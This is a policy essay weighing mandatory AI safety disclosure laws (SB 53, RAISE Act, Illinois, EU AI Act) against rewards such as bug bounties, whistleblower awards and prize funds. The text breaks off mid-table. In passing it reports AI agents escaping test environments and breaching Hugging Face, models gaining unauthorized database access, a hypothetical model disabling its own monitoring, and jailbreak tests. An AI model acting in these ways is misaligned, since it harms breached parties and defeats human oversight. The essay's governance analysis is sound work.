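# Can Rewards for Revealing Hidden Facts Replace Mandatory Safety Disclosure by AI Developers?

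## What AI developers know, and how others can learn it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, its staff test whether the model will help a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it will work around the controls people put on it. After the release, they watch how customers use the model and log what goes wrong. They also work with models that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer therefore knows much more about the dangers of its products than its customers, its investors or the government do.

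There are two broad ways to bring out such knowledge. Mandatory disclosure legally requires a developer to report specified safety facts to the public or to a government body. Rewards for revelation give a person an award, a bounty or a trading profit for revealing a fact that a developer has not disclosed. Securities regulators have used both for years, and software companies have long paid outsiders for finding flaws. For frontier AI, legislators have so far relied mainly on disclosure duties, all of them very recent.

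### Four kinds of hidden fact

An externally testable flaw is a failure that someone outside the company can find by using the model. For example, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) mentions that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The center found them far easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) and hijack (turn against the user's instructions) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testers needed the models, but not DeepSeek's files or help from its staff.

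An internal record is a fact known only inside the company, such as a test result, an incident log or the behaviour of an unreleased model. Suppose engineers use an unreleased model to write code, and it switches off part of the software that monitors it. The logs show this, but outsiders cannot reproduce the event because they cannot run the model. Sometimes outsiders can see part of an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have gained unauthorized access to external databases. The owner of a database may notice the intrusion, but only whoever ran the model has the record of what it was doing and on whose instructions.

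A broken commitment is a gap between what a developer says it does about safety and what it does. For example, a company might promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before its staff use the model widely, then skip the test to meet a launch date. To discover this, someone has to know both what the company promised and what it did, and usually only the promise is public.

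An untested risk is one that nobody inside or outside the company has looked for yet. A developer may have tested a model one copy at a time and never examined what several thousand copies do when they work together. The answer isn't in any document or known to any employee, so somebody has to do the research to find it. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose that these were choices.

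A fact can move from one kind to another. An untested risk becomes an internal record when an employee runs the test. A jailbreak that the company's testers found before release may become externally testable when the model goes on sale.

### The tools

The law can oblige developers to share what they know through four tools. A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is more general and comes earlier. It sets out how the developer will test its models for severe dangers and which safeguards it will apply depending on the results. In an incident report, the developer notifies the authorities that something has gone wrong. In an audit, an outside examiner reads the company's papers, questions its staff and judges whether it has complied with the law or its own framework. Developers can also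 use all four voluntarily, and several published system cards and frameworks before any law required them.

Three tools rely on rewards: whistleblower awards, bug bounties, and trading profits. A whistleblower award is a payment to a person whose information leads to a penalty, usually a share of the money collected, so it requires a rule that someone can break and a fine that someone can collect. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and privately report specified kinds of flaws. Trading profits don't require a sponsor to fund the reward. A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and buys them back later, keeping the difference if the price has fallen. This gives short sellers a reason to expose bad news. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, give traders a similar reason to look for facts.

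In their usual form the seven tools work as follows.

| Tool | Who pays | Who receives the information | What triggers the duty or the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The public | Release of a new or substantially changed model |
| Safety framework | The developer | The public | The developer's size; later, any material change to the framework |
| Incident report | The developer | A government agency | Discovery of an event on the law's list |
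| Audit | The developer | The auditor; then regulators and, in part, the public | The calendar, usually once a year |
| Whistleblower award | The state, out of the penalty | A government agency | A penalty that the information led to |
| Bug bounty | The developer or another sponsor | The developer | A valid report of a flaw within the terms of the offer |
| Trading profit | Other traders | The market | A price movement, or the event named in the contract |

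### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The act makes much of that voluntary practice mandatory. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the design as "trust but verify". Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies gain some power to check.

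**Who is covered.** A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Early on, few developers met the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

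**What developers must publish.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It has to cover ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that apply there
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves)
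- the response to incidents
- the risks of the company's own internal use of its models

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act lets the developer choose which tests and thresholds the framework contains but makes those choices binding, so a developer that breaks such a commitment violates state law.

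Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report mostly covers basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

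**Internal use.** The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. A large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office. The public does not see these summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

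**Catastrophic risk.** The act's central term has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
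- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or commit an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

Information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere does not count. Neither does lawful federal government activity, or harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share value is not property damage.

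**Critical safety incidents.** A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The term covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
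- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar, higher than in earlier drafts. The theft of a model's weights is not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. Only the clause on deception covers an event before it causes harm. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a company that learns of a specific and substantial danger to the public has no duty to report the danger itself to the Office. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the Office is only required to review reports from developers. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office will send the legislature and the governor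 a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated figures.

**False statements and penalties.** The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents. A separate chapter protects certain employees who report dangers but offers them no payment.

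California has since added to these rules. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Later that month, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom told state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

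### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions and most of its requirements. The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and judges mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

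New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments added the $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature first wanted fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, but the law now allows up to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

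Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Its deadlines and fines match New York's, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which neither of the other two states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act begins to apply on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines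 whether the company has complied with the act and its own framework and assesses its internal controls, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the regulator more initiative. Martino Lena reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. The act as adopted presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of the documentation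 goes only to the AI Office, on request, and is not made public.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Replacing mandatory disclosure with rewards may mean repealing existing mandates. California would then stop requiring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports by set deadlines, and would rely on people who gain by exposing what developers hide. Awards funded by penalties for breaking those rules would also end, unless the state funded them another way. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the White House has issued an executive order aimed at weakening state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, though the White House has not offered rewards in their place.

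A more modest proposal keeps existing laws and adds no new ones. Legislators often make this kind of choice. California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. The federal government has preferred promises to statutes. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. A supporter of rewards could offer bounties or awards for the facts that a missing rule would have covered.

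"Replace" can also refer to the facts rather than the statutes. On this reading, a reward replaces a mandate if it reveals the same fact, about as early, to people who can act on it, whether or not the mandate remains in force. If a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak privately, the developer learns of it, but the public, which would have read about it in a system card, may not. The three readings can call for different answers. For example, good results from bounties might persuade a legislature that it needs no new rule on jailbreak testing, but give it no reason to repeal the duty to report incidents.

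## The case for making developers disclose

Supporters of mandatory disclosure start from the problem that legislators need evidence about the dangers of frontier AI to regulate it, and the companies they would regulate hold most of that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning that California later followed. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and it heavily influenced SB 53, according to CalMatters, a California news site.

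### Evidence before rules

Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts early on thin evidence may write useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for firm evidence may have no time to respond if models suddenly become more capable. They propose laws that produce evidence by making developers publish what they know and let outsiders check it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SB 53. They expect the law to inform later policy and don't want it to settle how the United States governs advanced AI. If this reasoning is right, a state can justify a disclosure law before anyone knows what safe practice looks like.

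The checking matters because companies have misled the public about their own research before. Bommasani and colleagues note that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Their report doesn't suggest that AI developers have the same motives. It concludes that a government should use an industry's expertise but have someone independent test its claims, so it pairs disclosure with whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and incident reporting.

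People with very different politics support some form of mandatory disclosure. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, complained in a California Senate press release that the law required less of AI companies than of sandwich shops. Burtell and Mahmood make a conservative case for disclosure in *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute.

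In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how quickly they moved. OpenAI also wants a federal law, and its requests include independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A company's support is weaker evidence for such a law than it seems, because a developer that already publishes such reports loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same.

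### Coffee's argument about information

The economic theory of mandatory disclosure comes from securities law. John Coffee, an American law professor, published *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* in 1984. Schwartz, writing in Securities Regulation Daily (2020), calls the paper the canonical exposition of the modern theory.

Coffee treats information about companies as a public good. Using a fact doesn't use it up, and whoever finds it can't easily stop others from benefiting. Researchers therefore receive only part of the value of their discoveries, and too little research gets funded. Suppose it costs $300,000 to measure how often a model ignores an order to stop, and the figure would be worth $50,000 to each of a hundred business customers. The customers would gain $5 million in total, but none of them would pay for the study alone.

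Coffee also saw the opposite problem, which is duplicated research. When the first person to learn a fact can trade on it, several researchers will pay to find the same fact. If ten firms each run the $300,000 study, they spend $3 million on a number that the developer could have copied from its test logs. A mandate addresses both problems, because the company already has the fact and can give it to everyone at little cost.

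Schwartz disputes part of this, arguing that primary offerings, in which a company sells new shares, may not need mandatory disclosure. He points out that Coffee also saw some merit in the theory of voluntary disclosure. A company selling shares needs buyers, so it has reason to answer their questions. This reasoning applies poorly to AI developers, because many of the people their models endanger aren't buying anything from them. Coffee's point about duplication also applies only partly to AI. Several outside testers can each waste money rediscovering a jailbreak that the developer has already logged, but they can't obtain the developer's internal records by spending more.

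### Harm to third parties

A business customer can ask a developer about safety, negotiate a lower price or go elsewhere, but someone who falls ill from a pathogen that a stranger designed with a model's help never had that chance. Some recent victims of rogue AI agents didn't have it either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes agents that broke out of testing environments and infiltrated other companies, including OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

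Outsiders bear much of the harm, so a developer has too little reason to warn them. The developer also sees any help its report gives competitors as a drawback, although the public gains if a competitor fixes the same fault.

Supporters of mandates think private rewards have the same problem. A developer that funds a bug bounty will pay for the flaws that worry it. A short seller profits only if the share price falls, which requires investors to expect the company itself to lose money, so a danger to third parties may not move the price. This is a good argument against relying on developers and traders to fund the search, but a government or a charity could pay for facts that matter to third parties.

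### Comparable reports

Bommasani and colleagues collect warnings that three companies published about their models in early 2025. OpenAI reported a "Medium" risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the level 3 safeguards on its own scale. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. A reader can't tell from these statements which model was the most dangerous.

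Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want AI companies to make their disclosures more consistent and comparable. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardized and independently verified system for tracking harms. CalMatters found that only three of the 13 companies that a Stanford group studied regularly reported incidents.

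Rewards reveal one fact about one company at a time. If bounty hunters find twelve flaws in one model and three in another, the first model may be worse, or more people may have examined it. Bounties don't pay for tests that find nothing, but a regulator needs those results to work out how common a failure is.

The state laws only partly make disclosures comparable, because they let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. Representative Don Beyer's federal proposal would go further by directing the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. For comparability, that kind of mandate is better than California's.

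### Reports on a schedule

Supporters of mandates cite tobacco as a warning that disclosure can come too late. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. Lawsuits eventually forced disclosure of the evidence. The companies settled with state attorneys general in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The plaintiffs had a strong financial reason to expose the companies, but by the time they did, smoking had harmed the public for decades.

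A legal deadline requires disclosure whether or not anyone thinks the moment is right. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers tell the federal government every quarter, and after any material change, how far they have automated their own AI research. The reports would be confidential and are meant to keep officials from missing an advance while still writing standards for the previous one.

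Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently largely decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its controls. Rewards would give other people part of that decision but would not set a deadline for disclosure. A short seller publishes after building a position, and a whistleblower award is paid after a penalty. Bug bounties encourage faster reporting because a hunter who waits may lose the money to someone else, but they cover only the flaws that outsiders can reach.

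### Facts nobody would pay to find

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew the Founding Fathers as black women and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Burtell and Mahmood argue that the public discovered Google's changes to the model only because the images contradicted history so obviously. Nobody would have known to look for a subtler change, let alone offered money for evidence of it.

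Much of what a regulator wants to know is routine, such as which tests a company ran, who checked them and which tests it decided to skip. A duty to disclose can also make a company investigate. If the law requires it to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, staff have to consider the question and may identify a risk that nobody had tested for. A reward works only if a sponsor already suspects something or a searcher expects to be paid for looking.

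A sponsor could publish a long list of dull facts and offer a reward for each. But writing that list is most of the work of writing a disclosure rule, and the developer, who has the answers, could still withhold them. Legislators face a milder version of this problem, because they can list only the topics they have thought of and must leave the rest to the developer's judgment.

### Objections and replies

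The broadest attack on mandated disclosure comes from outside AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, review rules on consumer protection, lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights, and conclude that these rules fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics behind the rules, the incentives of those who must disclose and the limits on what readers can do with the information. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, sums up their view that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

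One scholar replied in The Regulatory Review that the two overreach and ignore many situations where mandates seem to work. Another contributor there pointed to studies of successful disclosure policies. A third accepted that disclosure often fails consumers but blamed governments for using it in place of real regulation.

Supporters of AI mandates have a further answer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mostly about patients, borrowers and shoppers, who face more fine print than they can read. The main readers of AI safety reports are regulators, researchers and journalists, who can study a long document and warn everyone else. I find no comparable answer on incentives, 

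since a company that wants to bury a fact can bury it from specialists too. Even so, the critique doesn't favour bounties. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to ask which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what kind would help.

For AI, the most relevant form of this worry is boilerplate. California and the European Union require developers to summarize their training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr 2026) argues that the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets stay hidden. Safety frameworks could likewise be filled with paragraphs vague enough to fit any model. Supporters reply that someone independent has to check the text. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification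 organizations, calls the state transparency laws progress but also wants outside verification. California's law doesn't require audits, so this reply concedes that the law is not enough on its own.

Cost is one reason for that gap. The sponsors of SB 53 dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold to meet opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends the result in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The law spares smaller companies the heavier duties, an exemption that rests on the assumption that they won't build the most dangerous models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill had already objected that efficient training could produce powerful models below its fixed computing threshold. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect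 and recommend that governments revise both the cutoffs and the measures they are based on.

Definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble, because new kinds of failure don't fit them. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but LawAI doubts that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident required it to, since the breach damaged no physical property (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a framework's key terms determine whether anyone can enforce it.

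Supporters of mandatory disclosure want to repair the existing duty. GovAI reports that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms that their agents had breached. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting, backed by the power to investigate serious cases. Wider definitions of a reportable incident would cover another such breach, but perhaps not a new kind of failure.

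## The case for paying for hidden facts instead

A disclosure rule has to describe the required facts before anyone knows them. The alternative is to offer money for important facts and let people work out where to look. Much of the case for rewards comes from a dispute over the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that has enforced disclosure by American companies since 1934. Critics of the SEC doubted that investors had gained anything from mandatory disclosure. If they were right, a legislature could repeal such a rule with little harm, and rewards would not have to achieve much to replace it.

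### Doubts about securities mandates

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, thought that admirers of the SEC had never checked whether it worked. A large official study had just called for stricter controls on brokers. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, Stigler (1964) objected that the study's case rested mainly on four handpicked firms. For his own test, he took large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928, before the SEC existed, and from 1949 to 1955, when companies had to register new issues with it, and compared their prices with the market average over the following five years. If registration protected investors, the later buyers should have done better against the market than the earlier ones.

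In the first year, buyers of common stock lost about 18 percent relative to the market in both periods. By the third year, the later buyers had lost 27 percent, compared with 44 percent for buyers in the 1920s. Stigler attributed the gap mostly to the issues of 1928, which made up a third of his earlier sample and were soon followed by the Great Depression. After allowing for the costs of regulation, he had "grave doubts" that the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar".

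Stigler's figures also show that returns on new shares varied much less after the SEC was created, so buyers ran less risk of a heavy loss. He suspected that registration had simply kept young companies out of the market, but Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, replying the same year, counted the narrower spread in the SEC's favour. His test also covered only the people who bought the shares. A similar test on AI might show that customers gained nothing from system cards, but miss any benefit to everyone else.

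In 1973 George Benston, an accounting scholar, studied the regular financial reports that listed companies have had to file since 1934. Some companies had published their sales figures before the law required it, and others had not. If the reports contained valuable news, the law should have affected the second group's share prices more, but Benston found no such effect. Sommer (1973), an SEC commissioner, replied within months in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, defending the mandate but first conceding that the question of what investors need to know invites either "frustrating generality" or insufferable detail.

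If the mandate added so little, companies must have had their own reasons to disclose. *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel (Virginia Law Review, 1984), explains these reasons. A founder who sells shares wants a high price, and buyers pay less for a company they can't judge, so the founder loses money by keeping quiet. Buyers may even assume the worst about a company that stays silent, which is the theory of unraveling. A company can make its statements more believable by hiring an auditor with a reputation to lose, or by having its managers keep a large stake. Haeberle and Henderson cite the paper for the potential advantages of a market regime, but Easterbrook and Fischel did not call for the mandate's repeal.

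Stigler's method has held up better than his conclusion. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, judges that later events supported extending SEC oversight to shares traded outside the exchanges, as the official study wanted, but it credits Stigler with pushing regulators to back their rules with economic evidence. Another ProMarket retrospective notes that much of the criticism he inspired assumes share prices already reflect the available information. No comparable price exists for the danger that an AI model poses to strangers. The securities critics therefore give legislators a reason to demand proof that a mandate works, but little reason to expect AI developers to volunteer bad news.

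### Searching without a list

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument against central lists in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. It is scattered among many people, and no planning authority can collect it all. Prices let people act on what they know without first explaining it to a planner.

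Hayek's argument supports paying for results in AI safety. California's legislators defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below their threshold. A fund that offered $1 million for the most serious safety failure not yet public could have paid for evidence of the breach even if nobody had imagined it beforehand. An engineer who notices something odd in a log is also better placed to see why it matters than a legislator who wrote a definition a year earlier.

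A reward can also uncover facts that involve no illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A private fund could pay for evidence of such a risk without waiting for a legislature to ban it.

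However, somebody still has to decide which facts deserve the money. In *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*, Hanson (1993) says that the sponsor of a research prize must either name a specific achievement in advance or give the judges wide discretion, which can hide bias. A sponsor of safety bounties who names specific failures is back to writing a list, while one who promises to pay for anything important leaves searchers guessing what the judges will like. Supporters of rewards can fairly answer that an important fact is easier to recognise once revealed than to predict. But a searcher who can't predict the judges' decision will want more money before starting.

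### Prize funds

The simplest scheme is a fund that buys evidence. A government, a charity or a group of worried customers provides the money, and a panel of engineers and lawyers decides whether a submission is genuine and important enough to pay for.

Marginal Revolution's *Truth Bounties* (2012) describes an early version, TruthMarket, which crowdfunded bounties on disputed public claims. Anyone could open a challenge by offering money for proof that a statement was true or false, and others could contribute. Once the total passed a threshold, the challenge went live and a neutral, scientifically trained group judged the evidence. A successful challenger took the bounty. If nobody succeeded, the person who opened the challenge got 20 percent of the bounty and the other sponsors got back about 80 percent of their contributions, according to the blog Gondwanaland. The blog's writer suspected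 that the site was largely a way to get publicity. The refund rule suits AI safety quite well because sponsors could commit large sums to facts that may not exist and recover most of the money if nothing turned up.

If outsiders can test for a flaw, the proof is a demonstration that the panel can repeat. *AI Safety Bounties*, from the research organization Rethink Priorities, suggests that hunters could first propose problems to explore, and organizers would then commit to prizes for certain findings. This avoids part of Hanson's dilemma, because the hunter supplies the idea and knows the terms before spending much. But most of the designs assume that the developer will cooperate, and in one, the expert panel works for the AI companies.

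Internal records are harder to verify. The panel might ask for a copy of a log, check its format against others from the same company and look for a second employee to confirm it, but it can't order the developer to open its files. Existing charitable funds for AI insiders avoid this problem by not buying evidence. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, lists organizations that provide free lawyers and grants towards legal costs. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests matching 50 percent of the money that whistleblowers lose.

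### Bounties written into contracts

A developer can also stake money on its own statements. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) proposes such a scheme for news and political speech. A speaker pledges money behind a claim, and anyone can collect it by proving to a dedicated body of private arbitrators that the claim is false. Readers can see whether a statement carries a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and who won. Arbel and Gilbert, both law professors, founded a nonprofit called Pledged to put the idea into practice, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

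Courts have enforced advertised rewards since at least 1892, when the English Court of Appeal made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who had caught influenza after using its product as directed, because the company had advertised that reward.

An AI developer might deposit $5 million with a bank and promise it to the first person who shows that the company skipped a biological weapons test it claims to have run. Business customers could demand such a promise as a contract clause when they buy access to the model. Arbitrators would judge claims, with test records or sworn statements from staff as proof. For the clause to be useful, the contract would also have to release employees from confidentiality when they give evidence to the arbitrators. This approach works well for broken commitments, but it doesn't address dangers the developer has made no promise about.

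News publishers could have posted bonds against false stories for centuries, but few ever did, as the economist Robin Hanson concedes in *News Error Markets* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* doubts that anyone wants to buy truth even if a market can price it. AI customers may be more demanding than newspaper readers, since a bank that connects a faulty model to its systems can lose a lot of money. Still, a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to sign unless large customers insisted.

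### Fine-insured bounties

Hanson's own scheme, described in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* on Overcoming Bias, would replace police and prosecutors with private bounty hunters. They would gather evidence, bring the case and collect a bounty if they won. The law would set a fine and a bounty for each offence, and fines would replace prison for almost every offence. Everyone would have to buy insurance that pays if a court finds them guilty, with cover of at least a few million dollars.

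For an AI developer, this would work in four steps:

1. The state defines a violation, such as releasing a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, and sets the fine and the bounty.
2. The developer buys insurance against the fine. The insurer asks about its tests and safeguards before quoting a premium, and may insist on changes.
3. A hunter, who may be an employee, finds evidence of a violation and takes it to court.
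4. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine and the hunter receives the bounty.

The developer never has to file a report. The insurer can refuse to cover a company that won't answer its questions, so it may learn about internal records that no outside hunter could reach. But it doesn't have to publish what it learns, and it may prefer to keep a client's bad news quiet.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests setting the fine at the social harm of an offence divided by the chance of detection, plus the costs of enforcement. If a violation does $10 million of harm and hunters catch half of all cases, the fine is $20 million plus enforcement costs. The bounty should be well below the fine, because hunters compete until they spend about as much on searching as they expect to win. If those search costs made up most of the harm, society might do better to legalize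 the conduct.

Hanson's idea has something in common with Stigler's. Stigler was shocked that the official study had dismissed surety bonds, with which a third party guarantees that a broker can pay. He called them the sensible and direct answer to the problem of financial responsibility. He and Gary Becker later proposed paying private enforcers a fixed bounty for each conviction, as Hanson acknowledges in *Robin Hanson's Work In Progress with Abstracts*.

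Insurance is the weak point in applying Hanson's scheme to AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurers can't handle the extreme risks of frontier models. It proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds might pay for a disaster, but Hanson's scheme needs someone to watch the developer closely and cover fines for dangerous acts that have not yet hurt anyone.

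### When a searcher looks

All these schemes depend on a simple calculation. A person who cares only about money will search if the chance of success (p) times the bounty (B) exceeds the cost of searching (c), so the bounty must be greater than c/p.

Suppose a sponsor offers $400,000 for proof that a developer's model has switched off the software that monitors it. (All figures here are invented.) An outsider could test the public version for $40,000 and has a 15 percent chance of making the model do it again. The search is worth $60,000 on average, so the outsider goes ahead. If a second, equally skilled tester joins, each can expect to be first only half the time, so the search is worth $30,000 to each of them, less than the $40,000 it costs.

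Now suppose that the event happened only in an unreleased model, and the evidence is a log inside the company.

| Searcher | Cost | Chance of success | Smallest bounty that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider testing the public model | $40,000 | 15% | About $267,000 |
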